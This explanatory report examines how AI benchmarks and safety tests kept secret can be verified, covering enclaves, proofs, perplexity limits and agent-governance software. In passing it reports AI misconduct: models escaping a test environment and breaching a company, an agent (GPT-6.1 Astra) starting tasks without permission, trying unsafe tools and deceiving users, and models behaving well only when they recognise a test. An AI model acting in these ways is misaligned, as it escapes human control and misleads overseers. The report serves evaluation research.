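| Method | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine run by a trusted third party | 0.053 s | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 s | 26 GB |
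| Secure computation | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the time here and up to 18% for the smaller models they tried. Schnabl and colleagues had much higher costs because their enclave had no graphics chip. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cost about twice as much as on an ordinary processor. By their own price table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. They report 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of the ordinary processor relative to the graphics chip.

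### Pilots with public institutes

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried an H100 enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test was tiny and used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of confidential material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and computing took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

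A pilot with real secrets followed in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

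The technical paper is more cautious. The protection is strong if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude, and if both sides can check that no software in the enclave sends data out. But Google could not rebuild its model entirely from open-source parts in time, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the cloud provider and part of the verification process as well as the company under test. An independent cloud provider would have made the pilot's guarantee considerably stronger.

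AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so the enclave provided no evidence about the grading. Trask, Messing and colleagues report no scores. The pilot showed that a developer and an evaluator can agree to use real secrets in this way, which the 2024 test had not shown.

The American standards institute NIST is also working on private testing. In March 2026, it announced joint research between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). NIST is also launching a programme called AITE, in which volunteers can have their models tested on unseen data in a closed environment. The first three tasks are in image analysis. Participants in AITE rely on NIST's independence rather than on a proof.

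Trusted hardware can fail, and Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on it. They suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the chips would expose the model and the tasks.

All of these trials used prompts with single answers, and none tested an agent. To test an agent, the enclave would also have to contain, or connect securely to, the software the agent works on and the tests that grade it. That seems feasible for coding tasks that run offline. A browsing agent is harder to test this way because its searches could reveal the task to outsiders. Model size is another obstacle, since the 2026 pilot used a single graphics chip and the largest models need many. *Training Witnesses* (2026) takes a more limited approach that can cover tests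 with an environment. Its leaderboard attests to an evaluation's inputs and outputs but does not verify the scoring.

### Secure computation

Secure multi-party computation removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. In a simple version with two parties, each splits every number it holds into two random-looking parts and sends one part to the other party. Neither can read the other's numbers, but together they can add and multiply the parts, then combine them to get the result. Each multiplication requires an exchange of messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word.

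This explains the figures in Rajore and colleagues' test, where secure computation took about 230 times as long as the ordinary machine and sent nearly 39 GB of data per item. Their items were about 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody in these studies has tried secure computation on an agent task, but at the same rate even this small model would need about 34 hours for a task in which the agent read and wrote a million tokens.

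The most efficient systems, including the one Rajore and colleagues used, also assume that both parties follow the instructions. They keep the model's weights and the tasks secret, though both sides must know the model's architecture. They do not show that the developer supplied the model it sells, or that the holder supplied the tasks it had committed to.

### Proving which model gave the answers

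A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to benchmark scores. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and translates the model into a long list of equations. The developer then runs the benchmark and, for each answer, produces a proof that it came from a model whose weights have that hash. A further proof can combine the answers into a score, so the individual answers stay private too.

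This kind of proof can hide the tasks from the public, but whoever produces it needs both the tasks and the model. Scale could not use such a proof to test a closed model without receiving the weights or showing the developer the tasks. The method is best suited to confirming a developer's claims about its own model. To hide the tasks from the developer too, the two parties would still have to produce the proof inside an enclave or by secure computation.

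Proofs used to be impractical for language models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219 GB key file to prove one step of a toy model with 250,000 parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, using exact arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for.

Costs have since fallen sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves all the calculations of the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If the time and cost per token stayed the same, proving a million tokens of agent work would take about six hours and cost about $16, which a holder could afford for an important result.

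Sable has two drawbacks for private tests. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's top-ranked next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions, so a score would strictly apply to the developer's product only if the developer sold that version. FlashProve, a concurrent system from Anthropic, hides the weights. It handles an open model with about 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks a single token.

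Others save time by checking only part of the computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values and reveals a small selection of them. This takes milliseconds, whereas an older system takes 388 seconds for a full proof of Llama-2-7B. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Like an audit of tasks, a sampled proof can miss a small deviation.

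A proof of an agent's SWE-bench Pro result would have to cover the model's calculations, the commands that the agent ran and the final tests, which can involve a whole software project. Even for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programs, South and colleagues considered code execution much harder to prove than the model's calculations. Xia and colleagues list a system called zkAgent, but the computational overhead they give for it is for GPT-2 on 512 tokens, a much smaller workload than that of a modern agent with tools.

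### Test sets that models cannot learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing tasks instead of keeping them secret, but in a form that a model can answer and not learn from. When a language model processes a question, it stores numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to process the question again. The holder would publish these stored numbers, one further internal state and the correct answer, but not the question. A tester would load the numbers into a model and let it continue from there. Training normally requires the original text, so the paper argues that the published version would be useless for training.

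Nobody has shown that this works. Al-Lawati and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, and they acknowledge attacks that recover text from the stored numbers. These attacks work well on an older type of model and much less well on many current ones. A simpler attack might be to load the numbers and ask the model to repeat the question. A developer who never saw the question could also keep the numbers fixed and train the model to produce the published answers, and the model would probably learn something from this.

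Different models store different numbers, so the tester would have to translate them from one model to another. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite encouraging research on related kinds of translation, but that research does not show that translation would preserve benchmark scores. They also concede that the idea is poorly suited to agent benchmarks. An agent's actions determine what it reads next, so the holder cannot prepare all the numbers in advance.

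### A correct score on faulty tasks

Even if Scale and Meta could run Muse Spark 1.1 on the 276 commercial tasks in a perfect enclave, readers still would not know how many of the sound tasks the model can solve. The attestation could prove that this exact model scored the published 51.5% on the tasks Scale had committed to, and that nobody at Meta saw them. But the enclave would run an overly strict test as written and record a correct solution as a failure.

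The proof would also not show whether the tasks represent the work that a customer needs done. Scale could commit to 276 unusually easy tasks, and every hash would match. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Proofs of computation can rule out a swapped model, altered tasks or an invented total. But a competent person has to read at least a random sample of the tasks to find out whether they are sound, and also has to know how the holder chose the tasks to judge whether they are representative.

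## What can release decisions rest on when the safety tests are secret?

Developers also use secret tests to decide whether an agent is safe enough to release. Some publish frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would find intolerable without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The full materials for such a test could help a real attacker, so they stay secret.

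The public then hears whether the testers found a danger. A claim that they found one needs far less evidence than a claim that they found none.

### Finding a danger and finding none

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has private "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in at least one of ten attempts. One complete run is enough to show that the agent can complete the range, so readers don't need to know what else AISI tested. They still have to trust AISI that the run was genuine and the network was realistic.

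Suppose instead that the agent had failed all ten times. It could still be dangerous, just as a set of tasks can contain faulty ones that a random sample misses. An agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. If the true rate were 1%, all ten attempts would fail about 90% of the time, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

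More attempts would solve only part of the problem. The testers may not have thought of the dangerous task, or may not have drawn out the agent's full ability. Users have much more time than testers and can apply techniques discovered later. The forum post *claude 3 5 sonnet* made this criticism of AISI's early test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which seemed to have involved only shallow access to the model. The post contrasts that test with Google DeepMind's approach of letting outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. If the filters stay on, testers can mistake a refusal for an inability.

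An agent may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. So a test that finds no problems is informative only to the extent that it was thorough, and outsiders usually can't see how thorough it was.

Incidents outside the tests can also reveal dangers. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated testing environment and breached Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A breached company can examine its own records, so this evidence doesn't depend entirely on what the developer reports.

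### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an agent meant to handle complex tasks with less supervision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) adds that the model could start tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

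The public knows roughly what went wrong, but the reports don't name the two evaluations or give the scores, the number of test scenarios or the passing mark. Jain also described a trade-off, in which an agent that is very careful about its scope may give up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this "laziness" than earlier models. Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company stopped a clearly dangerous agent or one that narrowly missed a strict standard.

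The claim that the tests found a problem is easy to believe because OpenAI gave up a product launch, and the news came out the day before its annual developer conference. A decision to release a model is weaker evidence about the test results, because the developer profits from concluding that the model passed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but without the earlier scores, outsiders can't tell how much it had improved or whether the passing mark had stayed the same.

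The decision also covered only the release. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and to build later GPT-6 models from it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called for government-approved regulators to verify developers' safety claims. AISI already tests leading models, but developers take part voluntarily. A regulator could confirm a developer's scores and passing mark without publishing the test scenarios. Such checks would matter even more for models that pass.

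### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives governments and the public a rough measure of how much agents can do on their own. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of the form

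$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and *β* = 1, for example, the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, and METR expanded the suite to 228 in January 2026. It has published some of the tasks, including the seven research tasks in the RE-Bench component, but keeps most of the suite private. METR has released its analysis code and the results of individual runs, so outsiders can refit the curve and test other assumptions, but they can't check whether a private task is sound or whether its grader accepted a bad solution.

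The longest tasks matter most for judging the strongest agents, but the January suite had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. If an agent solves 80% of these, the margin of error is about 14 points even if the tasks are independent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's newer results. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

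A LessWrong post, *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, also questions what the horizon measures. It points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones require much more specialist knowledge. A longer horizon may therefore partly reflect better knowledge of machine learning rather than an ability to keep working for longer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests a program can grade favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. The length of task that agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements. But a government would be misled if it read METR's time horizon as the length of any job an agent can do, and publishing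 the private tasks would not change that.

### Tests by a government and an industry group

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares models itself. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model led on almost every benchmark, by the widest margin in software engineering and cybersecurity.

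Outsiders can check part of the comparison thoroughly, because they can rerun the public benchmarks and download DeepSeek's models for free. For the private benchmarks, they have to rely on CAISI. Truong and colleagues trusted NIST's face recognition tests largely because NIST had no commercial stake in the result. But CAISI is an American agency, so it is not neutral when it compares American and Chinese models. CAISI could answer this objection by publishing results for each task and letting an institute from a third country inspect a sample of the tasks.

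Governments also need to decide whether to use agents themselves, and existing benchmarks offer limited help. For *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used an AI-assisted method to screen 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. They looked for benchmarks that have realistic public-sector tasks forming a whole process and that report cost and fairness as well as success. No benchmark met all their criteria.

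AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chat models give unsafe answers in twelve categories of hazard. Developers can prepare with 12,000 practice prompts, and the official grade is based on 12,000 hidden ones. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of each set and the prompts are independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 0.25 percentage points. Comparing the rates can therefore reveal even slight tuning to the practice set, provided the two sets are equally hard.

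No agent benchmark above is nearly that precise. But AILuminate achieves its precision by testing single answers, and a model that refuses in a chat to explain how to commit a crime might still commit one as an agent with access to a computer.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting how capable models may become, using a test that has no tasks. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

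Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is *e* raised to this number. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. With natural logarithms, which are standard, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47%.

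The figures are for a model that has been pretrained to predict a huge amount of text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from progress in pretraining. A benchmark measures only the abilities somebody thought to test, and it stops being useful once models solve it. Loss could in principle be an early sign of abilities that nobody has a test for yet.

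### Whose text, and who can read it?

OpenAI used held-out code from its own internal codebase. Keeping this text private guards against contamination.

Microsoft is the one other company that has used the text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on it with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because both split text into tokens the same way.

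Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists them as 0.313 for the first Claude, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company measures loss on its own code, so the gap between these figures and OpenAI's 0.761 doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead.

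Code full of standard phrases is easy to predict, so even a weak model gets a low loss on it. A model trained on other code by the same programmers also has an advantage. No model can reach zero loss, because all text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible on either company's code.

The units can differ too, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. For example, one model might split a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. The second model seems much better, but the total loss is 200 for both, so they predict the file equally well. Dividing the total by the file's length corrects for this. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests using bits per byte for future comparisons, and both models score about 0.29 in that unit.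 The companies would still need to use the same text.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves can be compared. Even that comparison requires care, because absolute and relative rates of decline give different results. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's figures and found that its loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in November, a rate of 0.043 a year. As a share of each company's starting loss, however, Anthropic's rate and OpenAI's later rate are both about 17% a year.

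OpenAI's sudden acceleration could be partly a measurement artifact, a worry that thezvi attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected the older figures for this. If AI models wrote some of the test code, newer models of the same family might predict it unusually well. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the sample's size and date, and the losses in bits per byte.

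### Would a limit on loss work?

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and for forecasting how strong a model will be. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's text | Anthropic's capability index |
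|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. According to Faisal, Kaplan writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper one. A low loss is therefore a reason to expect a capable model, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable.

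Outsiders can't reproduce either column of the table, because Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks. But they can check the ranking of o3 and GPT-4.5 on public tests, and the argument depends only on that ranking.

The second objection is that developers could manipulate the figure. A limit gives a developer a reason to look weak, unlike an ordinary benchmark, where it wants to look strong and secret tasks make cheating harder. Here the developer also chooses the text and runs the test. It could change how it ends pretraining, or format the test text differently from the training data, and report a worse loss without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a finished agent look weak on a broad set of benchmarks is much harder without either making it worse or lying.

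Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. His evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that had the same later training. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak support, as he partly admits. The audit is another private test, it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may explain its better score.

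Kaplan would track loss, the abilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Most of these measurements would also be private. Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees'. They could confirm that a developer had not changed the test text, trained on it, or altered the measurement between models. This seems more useful than arguing over which number to publish, since every number proposed so far depends on material that only the developer has.

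There may not be much time to agree. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

### Reporting on tests that nobody may see

*STREAM* (2025) is a standard for reporting safety tests, drawn up with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It initially covers tests for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, developers should explain what threat a test addresses, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and how people perform on the same test.

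A developer can answer nearly all of this without revealing a hazardous task. Disclosing the number of questions, or that the testers switched off the safety filters, doesn't help anyone make a weapon. *STREAM* also calls for developers to state what results would lead them to conclude that a dangerous ability is present or absent. A developer that states this before testing can't quietly change the passing mark after seeing a disappointing score.

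These answers matter most when testers report finding nothing. "The model failed our biological tests" could describe ten attempts by a model that refused to answer, or months of work by specialists on a model with no safeguards. Readers who know the number of attempts can calculate what success rate the tests could have missed, as with the ten attempts on the cyber range. They still have to trust the developer's account of its effort, and no report can list dangers that nobody thought of.

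OpenAI could report on GPT-6.1 Astra in the same way, although *STREAM*'s first version does not cover tests of deception or of staying within scope. The company could publish the number of scenarios in the two evaluations, the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor, and the passing mark. If it also published these figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, readers could see how far the released model scored above the passing mark that the shelved model missed.

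## What can a partly disclosed evaluation show about software that governs agents?

A company that deploys an agent can put runtime governance software between the agent and its tools to decide whether each action may go ahead. The software may allow an action, require a simulated run first, ask a person for approval, or block it. A buyer needs to know how often the software decides correctly, but its maker may publish only part of the evidence.

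*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes software that governs agents and reports that it got a perfect score on a private benchmark. The paper gives total scores but withholds the scenarios. The software is part of OSuite, a commercial product, so Wang's company, like Scale AI, has an interest in the results of its own test.

### A certificate for every action

An agent can do the same thing in many ways. It might publish a company's data by running a shell command, by calling a function in a software library, or through a session on another company's servers. A rule that looks for the shell command would miss the other two. Wang's system therefore describes every action in one standard record, called an action certificate, and applies its rules to that. It works in five steps:

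1. Before the action, the software decides whether to allow it or restrict it in some way.
2. It opens a certificate for the action.
3. It records what the agent was assuming at the time.
4. If the action needs approval, it waits for a person to decide.
5. It adds the outcome and the evidence, and closes the certificate.

The decision depends partly on where the action's effects end up, which Wang calls its externality. The certificate records, for example, whether the destination is public, whether the agent is using a company or personal account, whether the data is sensitive, and whether anyone can undo the action. The same command may upload a file to a colleague's folder or to a public website, but the public upload needs more caution.

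The certificate also records whether an approval could have stopped the action. Some runtimes, the environments agents run in, let outside software pause an action, while others only report it afterwards. The system then attaches a fingerprint of the record so an auditor can later check that nobody has altered it.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) compared 24 sources on evaluating and governing agents. They found that evaluations measure whether outcomes were good and governance standards define what should be allowed, but neither shows where a rule takes effect or how to prove later that it did. A complete certificate could supply that proof, though it would not show that the decision was right.

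### Twenty-four scenarios, replayed four times

Wang built a corpus of 96 traces by replaying 24 scenarios, called seeds, in each of four kinds of runtime: a software framework, a gateway that passes on requests, a hosted agent platform, and an "observer" runtime that mostly reports actions after they happen. The correct decision is to allow the action in 24 traces, simulate it first in 20, require approval in 28 and block it in 24.

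Wang compared the system with static rules and with a scalar heuristic, a simpler method that reduces each case to one number and compares that number with thresholds.

| Measure | Wang's system | Static rules | Scalar heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| Macro-F1 | 1.000 | 0.493 | 0.296 |
| Severe recall | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| Block precision | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.182 |

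Accuracy is the share of traces on which a method made the correct decision, and block precision is the share of its blocks that were correct. Wang never defines severe recall. It is probably the share that a method did not simply allow among the 72 traces that call for some kind of restriction, since 56 out of 72 gives the reported 0.778. It cannot be the share of the 24 dangerous traces that a method blocked, because no whole number out of 24 gives that figure.

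If so, the static rules, like Wang's system, never let a risky action straight through. They did worse because 60% of their blocks were mistakes. Reducing such mistakes is valuable, since a company may switch off software that keeps stopping legitimate work. The static rules apparently let no dangerous actions through on this corpus, but readers who see 0.583 next to 1.000 could easily conclude that they did. A program that blocked everything would also have a severe recall of 1.000, with an accuracy of 25%.

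A correct decision may also fail to prevent the action. A quarter of the traces come from the observer runtime, where the software may receive notice of an action only after it has happened. By the time it correctly decides "block", the data may already be public. Wang acknowledges this limitation and reports that receipt completeness was 0.516, meaning that the system received, on average, only about half of the receipts it expected. Receipts are the runtime's records of what happened at stages such as just before and just after the agent used a tool.

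### What the totals reveal

Every routing accuracy and rate in the paper corresponds to a multiple of 4 out of 96 traces. For example, the static rules made 56 correct decisions, the scalar heuristic made 36, and weakened versions of Wang's system made 84 and 88. We would expect this pattern if each method made the same decision about each seed in all four runtimes. The pattern doesn't prove that they did, because differences between runtimes could cancel out. But identical decisions are plausible, since the system is designed to treat an action the same way wherever it occurs.

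If the decisions were identical, a reader can work out roughly what the two simpler methods did. Macro-F1 is the key. For each of the four possible decisions, F1 combines the number of times a method chose it with the number of seeds that called for it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct choices}}{\text{times chosen} + \text{seeds that call for it}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the four results. The breakdown below reproduces every figure in the table above for the two simpler methods.

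| Decision | Seeds that call for it | Static rules chose it | Scalar heuristic chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 6 | 6 times (6 correct) | 10 times (6 correct) |
| Simulate first | 5 | never | never |
| Require approval | 7 | 3 times (2 correct) | 3 times (1 correct) |
| Block | 6 | 15 times (6 correct) | 11 times (2 correct) |

For the static rules, the four F1 values are 1, 0, 0.4 and 0.571, which average 0.493. No other breakdown fits if severe recall means what is suggested above and if, as the paper indicates, both methods blocked more often than Wang's system.

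Neither method ever chose to simulate an action first, perhaps because neither had that option. If so, they were bound to get 5 of the 24 seeds wrong, so even the best rules of this kind could have scored only 79%. A fairer comparison would have given the static rules all four options. Wang could settle the matter, without revealing anything about the scenarios, by publishing a 16-number table for each method that counts its actual decisions against the correct ones.

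### Zero errors in 24 scenarios

The usual formula for a standard error is no help with a perfect score. With *p* = 1, the term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, which would mean that there is no uncertainty at all. A better approach is to use the auditor's sampling formula in reverse, and ask what error rate *e* would leave only a 5% chance of a perfect score on *n* independent cases. That rate is the 95% upper bound:

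$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent case.

| What the perfect score covers | Cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All traces, if they are independent | 96 | 3.1% |
| All seeds | 24 | 11.7% |
| Seeds that call for some restriction | 18 | 15.3% |
| Seeds that call for a block | 6 | 39% |

The traces are very unlikely to be independent, for the same reason that coding tasks from one repository are not. If the software has the right rule for a scenario in one runtime, it will probably have it in the other three. Replaying the seeds helps test whether the system works the same way in all four runtimes, but it adds little evidence that the rules are right.

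Buyers will care most about the last row. Software that wrongly allows one in ten of the actions it should block would still block all six in a test about 53% of the time.

Even the 39% bound holds only if the six seeds are a random sample of dangerous actions, and nothing suggests that they are. Wang maintains the seeds as templates alongside the product. The people who wrote the rules probably thought of the same scenarios as the people who wrote the test, so the software's real error rate could be above any of these bounds.

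### Removing one component at a time

Wang also ran the system with one component missing, which is called an ablation. The results show how much each component affects the decisions.

| Version | Accuracy | Share sent for approval | Stable fingerprints | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.000 | 0.292 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Without externality | 0.875 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
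| Without approval enforceability | 0.917 | 0.375 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Without the integrity component | 1.000 | 0.292 | 0.000 | 0.708 |

Removing the information about externality caused 12 errors in 96 traces. The number of actions sent for approval also fell by 12, from 28 to 16, so every error must have been an action that needed approval but was no longer sent for it. The paper does not report whether the software blocked these actions, which would make the weakened version too strict, or allowed them, which would make it dangerous.

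Removing the information about enforceability caused eight errors, and the number of approval requests also rose by eight. So in all eight cases the software wrongly asked for approval. It may have made people review harmless actions, or given them the chance to approve actions it should have blocked. The totals don't show which. If the four runtimes gave identical results, this ablation changed decisions on only two seeds, and the previous one on only three.

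The third ablation, which removed the integrity component, is less informative. That component produces the fingerprints, so they were no longer stable without it. It has no role in choosing a decision, so accuracy stayed the same. The more interesting result is that 28 traces no longer had a complete proof. The same number of traces require approval, and they may well be the same ones.

Wang considers the ablations the most useful evidence for the system. They show that the components matter in different ways on this corpus. But because the full system agrees with every label, any decision that changes when a component is removed counts as an error. A component that affects decisions will therefore always seem to improve them, whether or not an independent expert would agree. To show that considering externality improves decisions, Wang would need labels from people who had no part in designing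 the system.

### Reasons for withholding the scenarios

Wang withholds the list of scenarios, the exact policy thresholds, the weights in the scalar heuristic, and the rules for particular connectors, saying that publishing them would turn the benchmark into an "implementation playbook". The commercial concern is understandable, and publication might also show attackers where the thresholds are. This reasoning applies much less to the scalar heuristic, which is included only for comparison.

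Although the benchmark is private, it is not a held-out test for the system with the perfect score. Wang's side has both the software and the corpus, and the paper does not claim that anyone kept the scenarios from the people who wrote the rules. Secrecy therefore does not protect this score as it protects scores on SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks, which the companies that build the models do not have.

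Wang acknowledges much of this, warns readers not to conclude from the perfect score that nothing remains to be solved, and describes the work as a systems proposal with "bounded public validation". Wang also concedes that control is weaker in some runtimes and that some results may not hold for later versions of the software.

A month later, *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) disclosed more about a related system that recognises when differently written commands are the same action. This time anyone can run the test, which has 96 seeds and 384 variants. The system scores 1.000 on all nine measures, several of which rest on fewer than a dozen checks. The production rules remain secret, so a successful rerun would show little about the product customers buy. The ablation table is also weaker evidence than the earlier one, because it lists the scores Wang expects each reduced version to keep.

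### Labels from other people

In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested similar software and released their code. VeriWeave Govern compares each action with a set of rules and checks whether the agent has supplied the required evidence, such as an approved change ticket. It denies the action if any rule forbids it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, evidence is missing, or no rule covers the action. It allows all other actions.

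In the main test, a program generated 60,000 cases and the correct decision for each. VeriWeave decided 98.88% of them correctly and never allowed an action it should have stopped. The 95% interval, 98.76% to 98.99%, measures only how much the score would vary if the same program generated new cases. Generating more cases this way would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the cases more realistic.

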